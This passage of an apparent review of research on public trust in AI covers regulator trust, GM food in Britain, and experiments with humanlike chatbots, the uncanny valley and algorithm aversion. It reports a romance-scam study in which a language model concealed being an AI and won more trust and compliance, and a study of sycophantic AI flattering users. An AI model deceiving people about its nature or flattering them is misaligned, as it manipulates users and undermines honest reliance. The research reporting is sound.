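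This result has not held up well. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with 1,070 people from the United States, Germany and the Netherlands and extended the list to 33 hazards. People who had more confidence in the regulators of a hazard still saw less risk in it, but the link was slightly stronger where people felt they knew more, the reverse of the original finding. When trust was one standard deviation higher, perceived risk was 0.15 standard deviations lower at low knowledge and 0.18 lower at high knowledge.

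The original result may have been a fluke of a small sample. Pauer and colleagues also suggest that people may feel less need of an official's opinion now that they can look things up online. For social media, perhaps the closest thing to AI on their list, participants rated their knowledge high (5.7 on a seven-point scale) but their confidence in its regulators low (2.8).

The researchers then explored whether control mattered more than knowledge. Trust predicted perceived risk slightly better when people felt they had little personal control over a hazard. The same increase in trust was associated with a fall in perceived risk of 0.13 standard deviations at low control and 0.10 at high control. The difference is small, and the researchers had not clearly specified the analysis in advance. If it is real, institutional trust should matter more to a job applicant screened by an AI than to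 someone who can close a chatbot window. Teaching the public how AI works would not make institutions irrelevant.

These correlations don't show that trust causes people to see less risk. People may trust those who run nuclear power because they already like the technology. In a review of the field, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people asked, and that most of the studies are surveys that reveal little about cause.

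### Genetically modified food in Britain

Genetically modified (GM) food shows what can happen when people depend on a regulator's assurance but doubt it. Shoppers can't see or taste the modification, so they have to rely on someone else to tell them the food is safe. In Britain, the authorities giving that assurance had recently been wrong about beef. After years of telling the public it was safe, the government conceded in 1996 that BSE, a cattle disease, had probably infected people.

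In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about GM food and again found Slovic's pattern, in which negative events affect trust more than positive ones. They also examined the role of prior beliefs, a concern because many people in Britain had already made up their minds about GM food. Someone who thinks GM food is dangerous may react to a reassuring test result only by questioning who funded the test.

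*Social Divisions of Trust*, Taylor-Gooby's study of the national debate "GM Nation?", describes a broader shift from deference to official judgements towards scepticism. One outcome was a move to involve the public more in decisions about risk. Distrust of officials can't explain all the opposition to genetically modified food. Some people simply disliked the idea of altering food genetically, and a more trustworthy regulator would have done little to persuade them.

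### Regulation instead of explanation

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, apply this line of thought to AI. They argue that the public encounters too many AI systems, often without noticing, to assess each one. In their view, people can relate only to AI as a whole, and trust it if they believe that someone competent is keeping it under control. They were replying to the many researchers who had tried to earn trust by explaining how individual systems reach their decisions.

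Drawing on Giddens, they say this would require auditors and companies to share a language for what makes a system trustworthy. Regulators would need the power to punish companies that break the rules, and the public would have to see them use it. Developers would document their systems for outside auditors, so ordinary people would not have to read the documents. The auditors' decisions would build up into something like case law.

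Knowles and Richards argue that explaining an AI's inner workings to the public could erode trust, because it implies that people need to check the system for themselves. Experts still need explanations, and the public should be able to challenge an AI in court.

The argument applies better to the bank's loan program than to the chatbot. Knowles and Richards wrote that members of the public are "subject to AI" rather than users of it, which was more accurate in 2021 than it is now. People who choose between chatbots need some information about them, though not an explanation of neural networks. The argument is also theoretical, and one of its recommendations is in tension with the asymmetry principle. Knowles and Richards want institutions to announce publicly when they find a harmful AI and withdraw it. Such an announcement is good news about the regulator but bad news about AI, and their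 theory works only if the good news outweighs the bad. Eiser and White's finding about policies suggests that it might, if people take the announcement as evidence of how the whole system works.

A harder problem arises if people distrust the regulator. Knowles and Richards partly concede this when they observe that politicians questioning Facebook in Congress showed too little technical knowledge to be trusted with writing the laws. They propose using expert auditors and relying on checks and balances instead of the goodwill of powerful individuals. But people who distrust the government have little reason to trust auditors it appoints. A second body could audit the auditors, but the same doubt would apply to it.

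People can sometimes escape this regress by looking at what a regulator does. They don't need to think well of its officials to notice that it fined a large company and that the company changed its product. Without such evidence, an official seal may add no trust, or may even make people suspect that the regulator and the company are too friendly. The British experience with GM food also suggests that a sceptical public may want a say in what experts permit, whereas Knowles and Richards want a public that can live unconcerned because experts are in charge. Visible enforcement therefore seems a plausible way to build trust where people are willing to consider what the regulator does, and much less certain where they are not.

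### Spillover or substitution?

These theories suggest two rival predictions about people who distrust institutions. The spillover hypothesis is that they will distrust AI too. Giddens wrote that science's reputation for reliable knowledge "spills over" into respect for most technical specialists, and disrespect could presumably spread the same way. The substitution hypothesis is that distrust of institutions will push people towards AI. Giddens described customers who give up on an expert and go elsewhere, and such customers can now turn to a chatbot.

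Research on nuclear power and GM food could hardly have tested substitution, the idea that people who distrust an institution turn to a technology instead, because neither technology can do a government's work. AI can do some of the work of a doctor, a journalist or a benefits officer, so it may attract people who are dissatisfied with all three.

If surveys found a positive correlation between trust in institutions and trust in AI, that would favour spillover, while a negative correlation would favour substitution. But a positive correlation could also arise because some people are trusting by temperament and rate everything highly, even if neither kind of trust affected the other. The correlation can also hide substitution in people's behaviour, as the following invented example shows.

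| | Trust in the benefits office (0–10) | Trust in AI (0–10) | Preferred decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 6 | The office |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | AI |

Ben trusts both the AI and the office less than Ann does, as spillover predicts. He would still rather have the AI decide his claim, because he distrusts the office slightly more. Researchers who measured only trust would miss this preference, and if they measured only preferences, they might conclude that Ben was enthusiastic about AI.

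The effect of distrust also depends on which institution people distrust. Distrust of the companies that build AI, or of the regulators that supervise them, should spill over to AI because those bodies are responsible for the product, while distrust of an office that AI might replace is more likely to make people favor AI as a substitute. Both hypotheses could therefore be true of the same person, and averaging that person's trust across institutions would obscure the two effects.

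Researchers could learn more by following the same people before and after an institution's public failure, or by running an experiment. They might show a random half of participants an accurate account of a benefits office's mistakes. Within each half, they would tell some people that the office runs an AI that decides claims, and tell the others that an independent body runs it. Everyone would then rate their trust in the AI and choose who should decide a claim. If the account lowers trust in the AI only when the office runs it, distrust of the office is spilling over to the AI. If the account leads more people to choose the independent AI, they are substituting it for the office. The trust ratings would show whether they had come to trust the AI more or, like Ben, only distrusted it less than the office.

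## Experiments that make an AI system more humanlike

A company can run an experiment to test whether giving its chatbot a human name and a friendly manner reduces customers' trust. Half its customers use a version with these features and half use a version without them, both running on the same software. The company then compares how willing each group is to rely on the chatbot. Researchers have run similar experiments with cars, robots and chatbots. In Vanneste and Puranam's theory, making an AI system more humanlike can raise or lower trust, so the most useful experiments are those that show when trust falls.

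### From a talking car to a chatty chatbot

A well-known early study found that humanlike design increased trust. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put people in a driving simulator with one of three cars: an ordinary car, a car that controlled its own steering and speed, or the same self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. Self-reports and behavioural and physiological measures showed that people trusted the car with a voice most to drive competently, although a name and a voice don't affect how well a car drives. After a simulated crash that another driver caused, they also blamed it less than the self-driving car without a voice. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* notes that later driving studies found similar gains.

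In 2014, a machine that talked well was still a novelty. Chatbots now converse fluently with or without a name, so naming one may have much less effect. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested this on a large scale with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024.

The researchers first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with the model for about four minutes, in their own language, about everyday matters such as food. Everyone knew it was a chatbot. Almost 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it conscious. When asked an open question about what had made it seem human or not, people mostly wrote about how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Many of those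 who rated the chatbot conscious may not have thought about it until they were asked.

For the second study, the researchers used these answers to build four versions of the chatbot and tested them with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They varied the chatbot's design and sociability separately. The humanlike versions had a human emoji and a local name such as Alex, wrote informally and varied how long they took to reply. The machinelike versions had a robot emoji and replied quickly every time. The sociable versions were warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the unsociable ones kept to the facts.

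Participants rated the version with both humanlike design and sociability 0.386 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than the least humanlike version. They then played a trust game with the chatbot. Participants had 100 points, worth real money, and the researchers tripled any points sent to the chatbot. Participants knew that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points.

People entrusted practically the same amount of money to both versions (d = 0.002, where d is the difference in standard deviations and 0.2 usually counts as small). The study was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 in either direction. People were more willing to talk to the more humanlike version, sending it more messages (d = 0.25).

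This result counts against the idea that humanlike AI provokes a fear of betrayal. In Vanneste and Puranam's theory, humanlike features raise trust mainly by making a system seem more able. Ratings of competence and intelligence did not change here, so there was little to offset betrayal aversion, which should have lowered trust. The chatbot was also trying to maximise its own points, which gave people an obvious reason to expect betrayal. However, extra warmth may have offset the fear. The humanlike version may also have seemed no more capable of making choices, since ratings of consciousness did not change and the researchers did not ask about intentions.

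### Brazil and Japan

Some effects differed between countries. Brazilians who used humanlike versions were keener to use the chatbot again, wrote more, saw it more as a friend and said they trusted it more. In Japan, participants who used the version with humanlike design but a factual manner were less keen to use it again, saw it less as a friend and said they trusted it less. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that familiarity with humanlike machines may make Japanese users quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

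The evidence for this contrast is weak. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. It also compared three versions with the least humanlike one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons, and about five of those would look significant by chance. In Japan, even the version with both humanlike design and sociability did not significantly raise perceived humanlikeness, so something else about the chatbot may have put people off, such as an annoying name or emoji.

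The main result also has limits. The chats were short and about trivial things, and all of them used GPT-4o, which writes in a sociable way even when prompted to stick to facts. The researchers wrote their analysis plan in advance but, because of an upload error, did not register it before collecting the data. The result is good evidence about how a chatbot's manner affects a casual user, but weaker evidence about how it affects someone asking which tablets to take.

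### An adviser called David

People have more reason to be suspicious of investment advice than of a chat about food. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people, more than 90% of them American, asked a simulated AI adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, was named David or given a bot number, and wrote in a friendly or procedural style.

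The friendly style raised perceived humanlikeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale and the photo raised it by 0.20, but the name made no difference. None of the three significantly changed trust in the adviser's competence (cognitive trust) or in its warmth and goodwill (affective trust).

The paper nevertheless concludes that anthropomorphism increases both cognitive and affective trust, based on a correlation between how humanlike people found the adviser and how much they trusted it (r = 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust). But the adviser's design explained only 1.6% of the variation in how humanlike people found it. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between people, and someone who likes an adviser may rate it highly on everything, including humanlikeness and trust.

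The lack of a measured effect on trust also doesn't rule out a small one. The fully humanlike adviser scored 0.35 standard deviations higher on perceived humanlikeness than the fully machinelike one. Even if the correlation between perceived humanlikeness and trust were entirely causal, that gap would raise affective trust by only about 0.35 × 0.59, or 0.2 standard deviations, and cognitive trust by about 0.14. With around 157 people using each version, the experiment could easily have missed both effects, though it would have been less likely to miss a large fall in trust.

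### Warmth and competence

Most experiments change several things about a chatbot at once. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) separated these changes. The 115 participants, whose average age was 21, each had 18 short exchanges with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half the participants, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence at minimal, medium or maximal levels. For the rest, they varied two kinds of empathy: understanding the user's feelings and seeming to share them. Participants rated the chatbot after every two exchanges.

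| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Change in humanlikeness (seven-point scale) | Change in trust (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No clear change | +2.31 |
| Understanding the user's feelings | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Seeming to share the user's feelings | +0.49 | No clear change |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, without making the chatbot seem clearly more human. Nothing that made it seem more human reduced trust. The larger effect of competence may help explain why Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no change, since their humanlike chatbot seemed no more competent than the machinelike one.

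It doesn't explain why warmth raised trust in one experiment and apparently not in the other. Kadambi and colleagues' participants saw nine combinations one after another, so the differences must have been easy to notice, and they gave ratings instead of risking money. Nearly all the benefit of warmth came from the increase from minimal to medium. A chatbot with minimal warmth may have seemed cold or rude, which would lower trust for reasons that have little to do with its being a machine. Commercial chatbots are already fairly warm, so a company that makes its chatbot friendlier is probably moving from medium towards maximal warmth, where Kadambi and colleagues found no further gain in trust.

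### A machine that does not seem to choose

Researchers can also test betrayal aversion by removing the other player's choice while keeping the risk the same. Delle Foglie and colleagues did this in a trust game by replacing a human player with a machine that reproduced human choices with the same probabilities, much like the urn in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment.

The researchers checked that replacing the person with a machine did not change what participants expected the other side to do, or how they felt about ambiguity (not knowing the odds). Both betrayal aversion and attitudes to ambiguity affected trust. Participants still trusted the machine more after the researchers accounted for these attitudes and expectations, so betrayal aversion does not explain the whole gap. Software that reads facial expressions detected more anger towards human partners than towards machines while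 participants were still deciding. This fits the idea that people anticipate betrayal, because they were angry before they could know whether the partner would betray them.

People therefore seem to judge a machine more leniently than a person when it merely reproduces the odds of human behaviour. But the participants' only alternative to the machine was a real person. To test whether trust falls as a machine becomes more humanlike, the researchers could keep the odds fixed, give the same machine a voice and a face, and tell people that it makes its own decisions.

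### The uncanny valley

Trust might also fall for reasons unrelated to betrayal. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human. Liking then drops sharply, and people find the robots eerie. It recovers only when a robot is nearly indistinguishable from a person. Mori called this drop the uncanny valley. A waxy face can unsettle people even when they have nothing to lose.

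Some of the best evidence that the uncanny valley affects trust comes from Mathur and Reichling (2016), whose work is described in the review *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025). Participants rated photographs of real robots' faces for how humanlike or how likeable they were. In a further experiment, participants decided how much of a virtual $100 to entrust to each robot. Liking and trust followed similar curves, with a dip for faces that were almost human. The dip did not depend on whether a face looked cheerful or gloomy, and it appeared again with faces the researchers had composed digitally.

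The wider evidence is mixed. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies, 41 of which tested whether the uncanny valley affects trust or something close to it, such as credibility or willingness to follow advice. Seventeen of the 41 reported a direct effect, and 24 reported an effect that was indirect or depended on other factors. Ten studies reported both kinds. The other ten found that people felt uneasy but were no less trusting. The reviewers classified the studies by each study's own interpretation of its results.

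Most participants only looked at pictures, watched videos or read transcripts. No study in the review measured trust through people's behaviour while they interacted with a robot or an on-screen character in real time. Trust that falls when people see a photograph might recover after ten minutes of useful help, or fall further when the face starts to move.

A text chatbot has no face, but people may still like it less if its manner seems too humanlike. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of Llama, an open model made by Meta, to create five versions that ranged from cold and formal to intensely relationship-seeking. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with these versions every weekday for four weeks. People liked a moderately relationship-seeking version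 best and the most extreme version somewhat less. The researchers compare this drop to the uncanny valley and suggest that strong displays of emotion or claims of lived experience may go beyond what people accept from a machine.

Kirk and colleagues did not measure trust directly. Their closest measure was reliance, which included acting on the model's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Reliance was 2.7 points higher on a 100-point scale for the relationship-seeking versions than for the cold ones, although people found the two equally helpful. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A study that uses a single short chat, like Schimmelpfennig and colleagues', therefore probably measures a friendly chatbot's appeal when it is highest.

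### Machines that seem to feel

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies*, argued that the uncanny valley occurs because a humanlike face suggests that the machine can feel. In one experiment, people watched a video of a robot filmed either from the front, showing its face, or from behind, showing its wiring. Those who saw its face found the robot more unsettling and thought it more capable of feeling. In another, people read about a computer that could feel, one that could plan and control itself, or one that was merely powerful. The computer that could feel was the most unsettling.

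If this is right, the capacity that Vanneste and Puranam emphasise is not the one that makes people uneasy. Their theory is about perceived agency, which better matches the computer that could plan. But the experiments measured unease, not willingness to depend on the machine. Alipour and colleagues also consider the study weak evidence about the uncanny valley, because it used only one robot, which isn't enough to show a curve.

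More recent research on chatbots gives partial support. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* found that people who attributed feelings to ChatGPT took less of its advice. But the task was to say which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and people might prefer a machine with feelings for advice about a personal matter such as a divorce. Unlike that study, an experiment by Kadambi and colleagues varied whether a chatbot seemed to share feelings, and it found no fall in trust.

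The same study of ChatGPT also asked participants whether it was conscious. About 43% said it was clearly not, and the others thought it at least possible. People who considered it more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (r = 0.25), but they did not follow that advice more often. Alipour and colleagues describe a similar result in an earlier experiment by Kulms and Kopp. Participants reported more trust when an agent looked more human, but whether they followed its advice depended mostly on how good the advice was. A company that only surveys its customers could therefore conclude that a humanlike design has increased trust when it has barely changed what people do.

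What a chatbot writes affects whether it seems to have feelings. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which signs of self-reflection and emotion did more than apparent knowledge to make chatbots seem conscious, though the same sign could make a chatbot seem more conscious to one person and less so to another. In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants who had used a relationship-seeking model for a month were about 5 points more inclined, on a hundred-point scale, to believe that AI is actually conscious than those who had used a cold one. A single conversation had no such effect. If apparent feelings do reduce trust, that effect might also take weeks to appear.

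### A threat to being human

People may also dislike humanlike machines because they want humans to remain special. In *Blurring Human–Machine Distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) tested this by showing people pictures of mechanical robots, humanoid robots with a roughly human shape, and androids that looked like real people. Participants thought androids could do the most damage to humans and human identity, and mechanical robots the least. In the first of two studies, the robots' appearance explained this concern and their apparent minds did not, which is hard to reconcile with Gray and Wegner's explanation. In the second, the researchers traced the concern to a sense that androids blur the line between humans and machines.

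Worrying about humanity isn't quite the same as distrusting a product. A hotel guest might dislike what androids imply about being human and still hand one a suitcase. There is also little evidence connecting the two. Alipour and colleagues selected studies for their relevance to the uncanny valley, and only one of the studies they reviewed measured unease as a threat to human identity.

Chatbots have no humanlike appearance, so any threat people feel from them presumably comes from their ability to write and reason. People may respond by changing their idea of what makes humans special. *The Embodied Hijack*, a review, cites evidence that exposure to large language models alters which attributes people consider uniquely human. Someone who stops thinking of fluent writing as uniquely human may no longer feel threatened by a machine that can do it. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first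 study, 76% of participants said they would prefer a more humanlike AI than the one they had just used, which also gives little sign of widespread alarm.

### An AI that passes for a person

Mori's curve rises again once a machine is indistinguishable from a human, and an experiment on romance scams came close to that condition. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants exchanged messages with a human partner and a language model for seven days. The human and the model followed the same instructions for building trust, and the model was also told never to reveal that it was an AI. At the end, participants trusted the model more than the human and were more likely to comply with its requests.

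This doesn't refute Vanneste and Puranam's suggestion about the Turing test, because their theory applies to people who know that they are dealing with an AI. Participants who thought both partners were human should have expected betrayal equally from each, so they probably trusted the model more because it was better at conversation. The experiment does show that humanlike conversation is not inherently off-putting, even over a week.

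### Which cues, tasks and people produce a fall

The clearest falls in trust come from almost-human faces, though such faces don't always reduce trust. In a study by Weisman and Peña that Alipour and colleagues describe, people who saw an AI-generated talking head with their own face found it eerie, and the eerier they found it, the less they trusted the messages. Kim (2022) found that highly realistic avatars, or on-screen characters, were eerier than cartoonish ones but equally trustworthy. In text, a human name, informal writing and a warm manner did not reduce trust on average in any of the chatbot experiments here. The closest result to a fall was the lower appeal of Kirk and colleagues' most extreme model.

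Age seems to affect how much people trust humanlike robot faces. Alipour and colleagues report that Tu and co-workers (2020) showed robot faces to 255 adults. Those under 60 found almost-human robots less trustworthy, but those aged 60 to 87 trusted robots more the more humanlike they looked. A company designing a care-home robot might therefore get misleading results if it tested the face on students.

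Knowledge of the subject may matter too. In Reani and colleagues' study, people who felt knowledgeable about finance saw slightly more risk in following the adviser if they found it more humanlike, while people who knew little saw slightly less. Each extra point of perceived humanlikeness went with about 0.10 points more risk for the first group and 0.05 less for the second on a seven-point scale, counting both the direct link and the one through cognitive trust. These are correlations, so they don't show that making an adviser more humanlike would cause knowledgeable people to see more risk.

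A robot's task can also weaken the uncanny valley. In another study in the review, Jung and colleagues (2021) showed 505 people pictures of five robots and described them as either tutors or hotel receptionists. Trust dipped at intermediate levels of humanlikeness in both jobs, but less for the tutors. People may overlook an odd face when they think the robot has expertise.

Fear of betrayal should depend on whether the system could gain at the user's expense, but no experiment here varied both this and how humanlike the system was. Kormylo varied the risk of betrayal but not how humanlike the algorithm was, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did the reverse. If Vanneste and Puranam are right, a warning that an adviser might cheat should reduce trust more when the adviser is called David and has a human voice than when it is a bot identified by a number.

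## Studies of how AI progress, mistakes and knowledge of AI affect trust

A chatbot can get more things right without becoming friendlier. In Vanneste and Puranam's theory, this should raise trust by making it seem more able, but it could also make it seem more like an agent, and so make people fear betrayal. Researchers have tested how people react to news of AI advances and to stories about AI that suddenly becomes more intelligent. Others have let people see algorithms fail, or compared people who know a lot about AI with people who know little.

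### News of AI advances

In March and April 2024, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025, *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*) showed short news excerpts to 1,491 people from a panel that represents American adults. A random half read about AI advances in linguistics, medicine and dating, and the other half read about advances in the same fields that did not involve AI. After each excerpt, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted the advance.

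| Field | AI news | Other science news | Trust in the AI advance compared with the other (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | Babies learn language through rhythm | −0.75 |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer, still in preclinical studies | −0.23 |
| Dating | Relationships with chatbots such as Replika | The brain chemistry of romantic love | −1.22 |

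In every field, people trusted the AI advance less than the advance in other science. The experiment can't show whether news of AI progress reduces trust in AI, because Nikolova and Angrisani did not measure trust beforehand or include a group that read no news. The AI excerpts might have raised readers' trust in AI and still left it below their trust in other science.

The excerpts also differed in ways other than whether they involved AI. Replika is a product, so people asked whether they trust it may consider whether it is good for lonely people. The brain chemistry of love is a research finding, so people asked the same question about it are mostly judging whether it is true. The two medical excerpts are a fairer comparison because both describe tools against cancer, and the trust gap between them was the smallest. Women trusted the medical AI advance 0.35 standard deviations less than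 the other medical advance, while men trusted the two about equally.

Participants also rated how well they understood each advance, how much it could benefit humanity, and how afraid and how excited it made them. Together, these ratings explained about 90% of the trust gap in medicine, 64% in dating and 46% in linguistics. Fear was the largest of the four factors in linguistics but explained little of the gap in medicine, where participants were mainly less excited about the AI. In dating, they saw less benefit to society. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, a plain-language account by the same researchers, suggests that AI can feel unnatural in something as personal as a relationship.

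Understanding explained almost none of the medical gap, so teaching patients how image recognition works would probably not close it. But people gave all these ratings just after reading, and distrust of an advance may have led some of them to rate its benefits lower.

### Ability and goodwill

The reaction to AI in dating suggests that people care about more than whether a system works. In August 2023, 1,506 Americans answered an online survey about AI in education, health care and the creative arts. They rated how capable AI was at various tasks, and whether using it would be in the best interest of the students, patients or audience. On average, they rated its ability above its benevolence in all three fields, and the gap was widest in education. One respondent thought AI was very capable in 99% of cases but worried about whoever had programmed it. Another complained that image generators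 used artists' work without their consent.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret because respondents rated ability on a scale of capability and benevolence on a scale of agreement. The benevolence question also doesn't quite measure intentions, since a respondent could think a chatbot that writes a pupil's essay is bad for the pupil even if it does exactly what the pupil wants. People who were more familiar with AI rated it more capable in every field and more benevolent in health care and the arts, but less benevolent in education. Perhaps they were more aware of how easily students can use chatbots to avoid learning.

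People who think an AI is more intelligent also tend to credit it with more goodwill, though this link is weaker than the one between perceived intelligence and perceived ability. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an AI assistant built into an online platform, people who rated the assistant's intelligence one standard deviation higher rated its ability 0.65 standard deviations higher, its integrity 0.49 and its benevolence 0.36. When the researchers controlled for perceived intelligence, people who saw the assistant as more humanlike were more inclined to think it cared about their interests. A theory that stresses only the fear of betrayal would not predict this.

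Announcing good intentions may not convince people of them. In an experiment for the thesis *Understanding affective trust in AI*, some participants read that five AI applications were meant to serve human welfare, but this did not make the applications seem more benevolent.

### When capability seems threatening

Psychologists who study first impressions hold that people want to know whether a stranger wishes them harm and whether the stranger could carry it out. The more able someone seems, the more their perceived intentions matter. For example, a more capable AI assistant is better at finding a cheap mortgage if it serves its user, but better at selling an expensive one if it secretly serves the lender. On this reasoning, AI progress should raise trust among people who think AI serves them and lower it among people who think it serves somebody else.

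People may not judge an AI's intelligence and its morality separately. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants, mostly British, to test whether people infer that a more intelligent AI is also more moral. In one pilot study, participants read either optimistic or pessimistic expert forecasts of how intelligent AI would become. Those who read the optimistic forecasts expected future AI to be more moral and trustworthy, but also more dangerous.

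In the last study, 365 people each read about a breakthrough that took either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI from very low intelligence to superintelligence. Myers and Everett defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so nothing in the story implied that OmegaAI's goals had improved. Participants still expected OmegaAI to care more about fairness, helping others and avoiding harm (d = 0.92), and to become both more trustworthy (d = 0.78) and more dangerous (d = 0.46). They expected Tom's trustworthiness to rise much less (d = 0.22).

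Participants who expected a larger improvement in the agent's motives also expected a larger rise in trustworthiness and a smaller rise in danger. But among people who expected the same improvement in motives, those who expected a greater gain in moral understanding expected a slightly smaller rise in trustworthiness. This correlation was weak, but it is consistent with people finding skill without goodwill threatening, as with a con artist who understands very well what other people think is right.

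Some of the gain in trust may reflect OmegaAI's low starting point, because few people would depend on a very unintelligent AI for anything. In two pilot studies, the AI began at about the level of current models. Increasing its intelligence then made it seem more moral but also more dangerous, and the gain in trust that Myers and Everett highlight came from increasing its morality instead. Across all nine studies, intelligence had an inconsistent effect on perceived danger. The researchers suggest that intelligence makes an AI seem better able to do harm but less inclined to, so it could raise or lower perceived danger overall.

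Myers and Everett consider it risky to infer that an AI is moral because it is intelligent. They draw on the orthogonality thesis, a claim from AI safety research that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goals. More capable models currently tend to match human moral judgments better, but the researchers attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Someone who credits intelligence instead might keep trusting new models even if a company cut back on that training.

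These results are compatible with Nikolova and Angrisani's, because a patient can trust a capable diagnostic program more than a weak one and still trust it less than a new drug.

### Fears about AI in six occupations

The qualities people look for in an AI depend on the job it would do. For *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (2026), Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. People feared AI in a job more when they saw a larger mismatch between the psychological traits the job needs and the traits AI has. The researchers had registered this prediction in advance, and a model based on the mismatch also predicted how these fears varied between countries.

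The mismatch could explain why people welcome an AI system in a radiology department but find the same system alarming in a hospice. It also implies that progress in AI reassures people only if it adds the trait they think is missing. For example, a chatbot's higher score on a law exam would do little to reassure someone who thinks a judge needs mercy.

According to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, people in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States feared AI more, especially as doctors and judges, while people in Japan, China and Turkey feared it less. Under the mismatch model, two countries could differ because their people expect different things of a judge or because they see AI differently. A company would need to know which explanation applies, because it can change its product much more easily than it can change what people expect of judges.

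The survey does not establish that the mismatch causes the fear, since people who already fear AI may be unwilling to credit it with sincerity or compassion. The mismatch also doesn't show whether a fear is justified. Dong and colleagues think some of these fears are legitimate concerns for developers to address, while others may put people off a useful technology. High fear doesn't have to mean low trust either, because Myers and Everett's participants expected trustworthiness and danger to rise together.

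### When an algorithm makes a mistake

People learn how capable a system is from news stories and vignettes, but users also see it fail. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. They called this avoidance erroneous in their paper's title because people who abandon a better forecaster make worse forecasts. In 2019, Logg and colleagues described "algorithm appreciation", a preference for an algorithm's judgment over a person's in some settings. In *Human Trust in AI*, a review of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) argues that people's responses to algorithms depend on the situation, including what they know about the algorithm's performance, rather than on a general aversion or fondness.

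It can be reasonable to give up on an algorithm after one mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user thinks a new forecasting program is equally likely to be good (wrong 5% of the time) or bad (wrong 30% of the time). If its first forecast is wrong, the chance that it is bad rises from 50% to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%. If it makes 20 correct forecasts before its first mistake, that mistake raises the chance only from 0.2% to 1.3%. An early error should therefore damage trust much more than a late one. It would still be unreasonable for the user to replace the program with a person who has a worse record, or to forgive a person for errors that would lead the user to reject the program.

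Several experiments that Irlenbusch describes suggest that a track record helps people trust algorithms. Filiz and colleagues found that algorithm aversion in forecasting tasks declined as participants gained experience and saw how well the algorithm did. Germann and Merkle found no general aversion to algorithms among people who delegated investment decisions. These investors cared more about returns than about whether a person or an algorithm produced them, although they had trouble telling skill from luck. When Chevrier and colleagues had people choose between algorithmic forecasters, expected payoffs influenced the choice more than the frequency or size of the forecasters' errors.

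People can also be too forgiving of AI's mistakes. In another experiment, Chevrier and a different team found that participants were more likely to follow poor advice from an algorithm than from a person, and earned less as a result. Klingbeil and colleagues found that people sometimes followed AI advice that contradicted the information in front of them.

People sometimes hesitate to rely on AI for reasons that have little to do with AI itself. Ivanova-Stenzel found that participants underused superior agents, whether human or AI, apparently because they wanted to keep the decision for themselves. Allen and Choudhury found that experienced workers resisted algorithmic advice more because they felt more accountable for the consequences of following bad advice. A doctor who could be sued over a program's mistake, for example, has a good reason to double-check its output even if she thinks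 highly of the program.

Trust in software may also decline because people expected too much at first. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a 2020 review which found that trust in virtual AI, which has no robot body, tended to start high and fall with use, possibly for this reason. That review predates ChatGPT. Today's chatbots are far more capable, but their remaining mistakes can be harder to spot because they are written as fluently as everything else, and mistakes that users don't notice don't lower their trust.

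Irlenbusch's review, which runs to 2026, includes no experiment comparing how readily people forgive a current chatbot and a person for the same mistake. The chatbot research it does include gives more reason to worry about people accepting bad answers. For example, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic AI, which flatters its users and agrees with them, made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair their conflicts with others. Few of those users would have counted the flattery as an error.

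### AI literacy and receptivity

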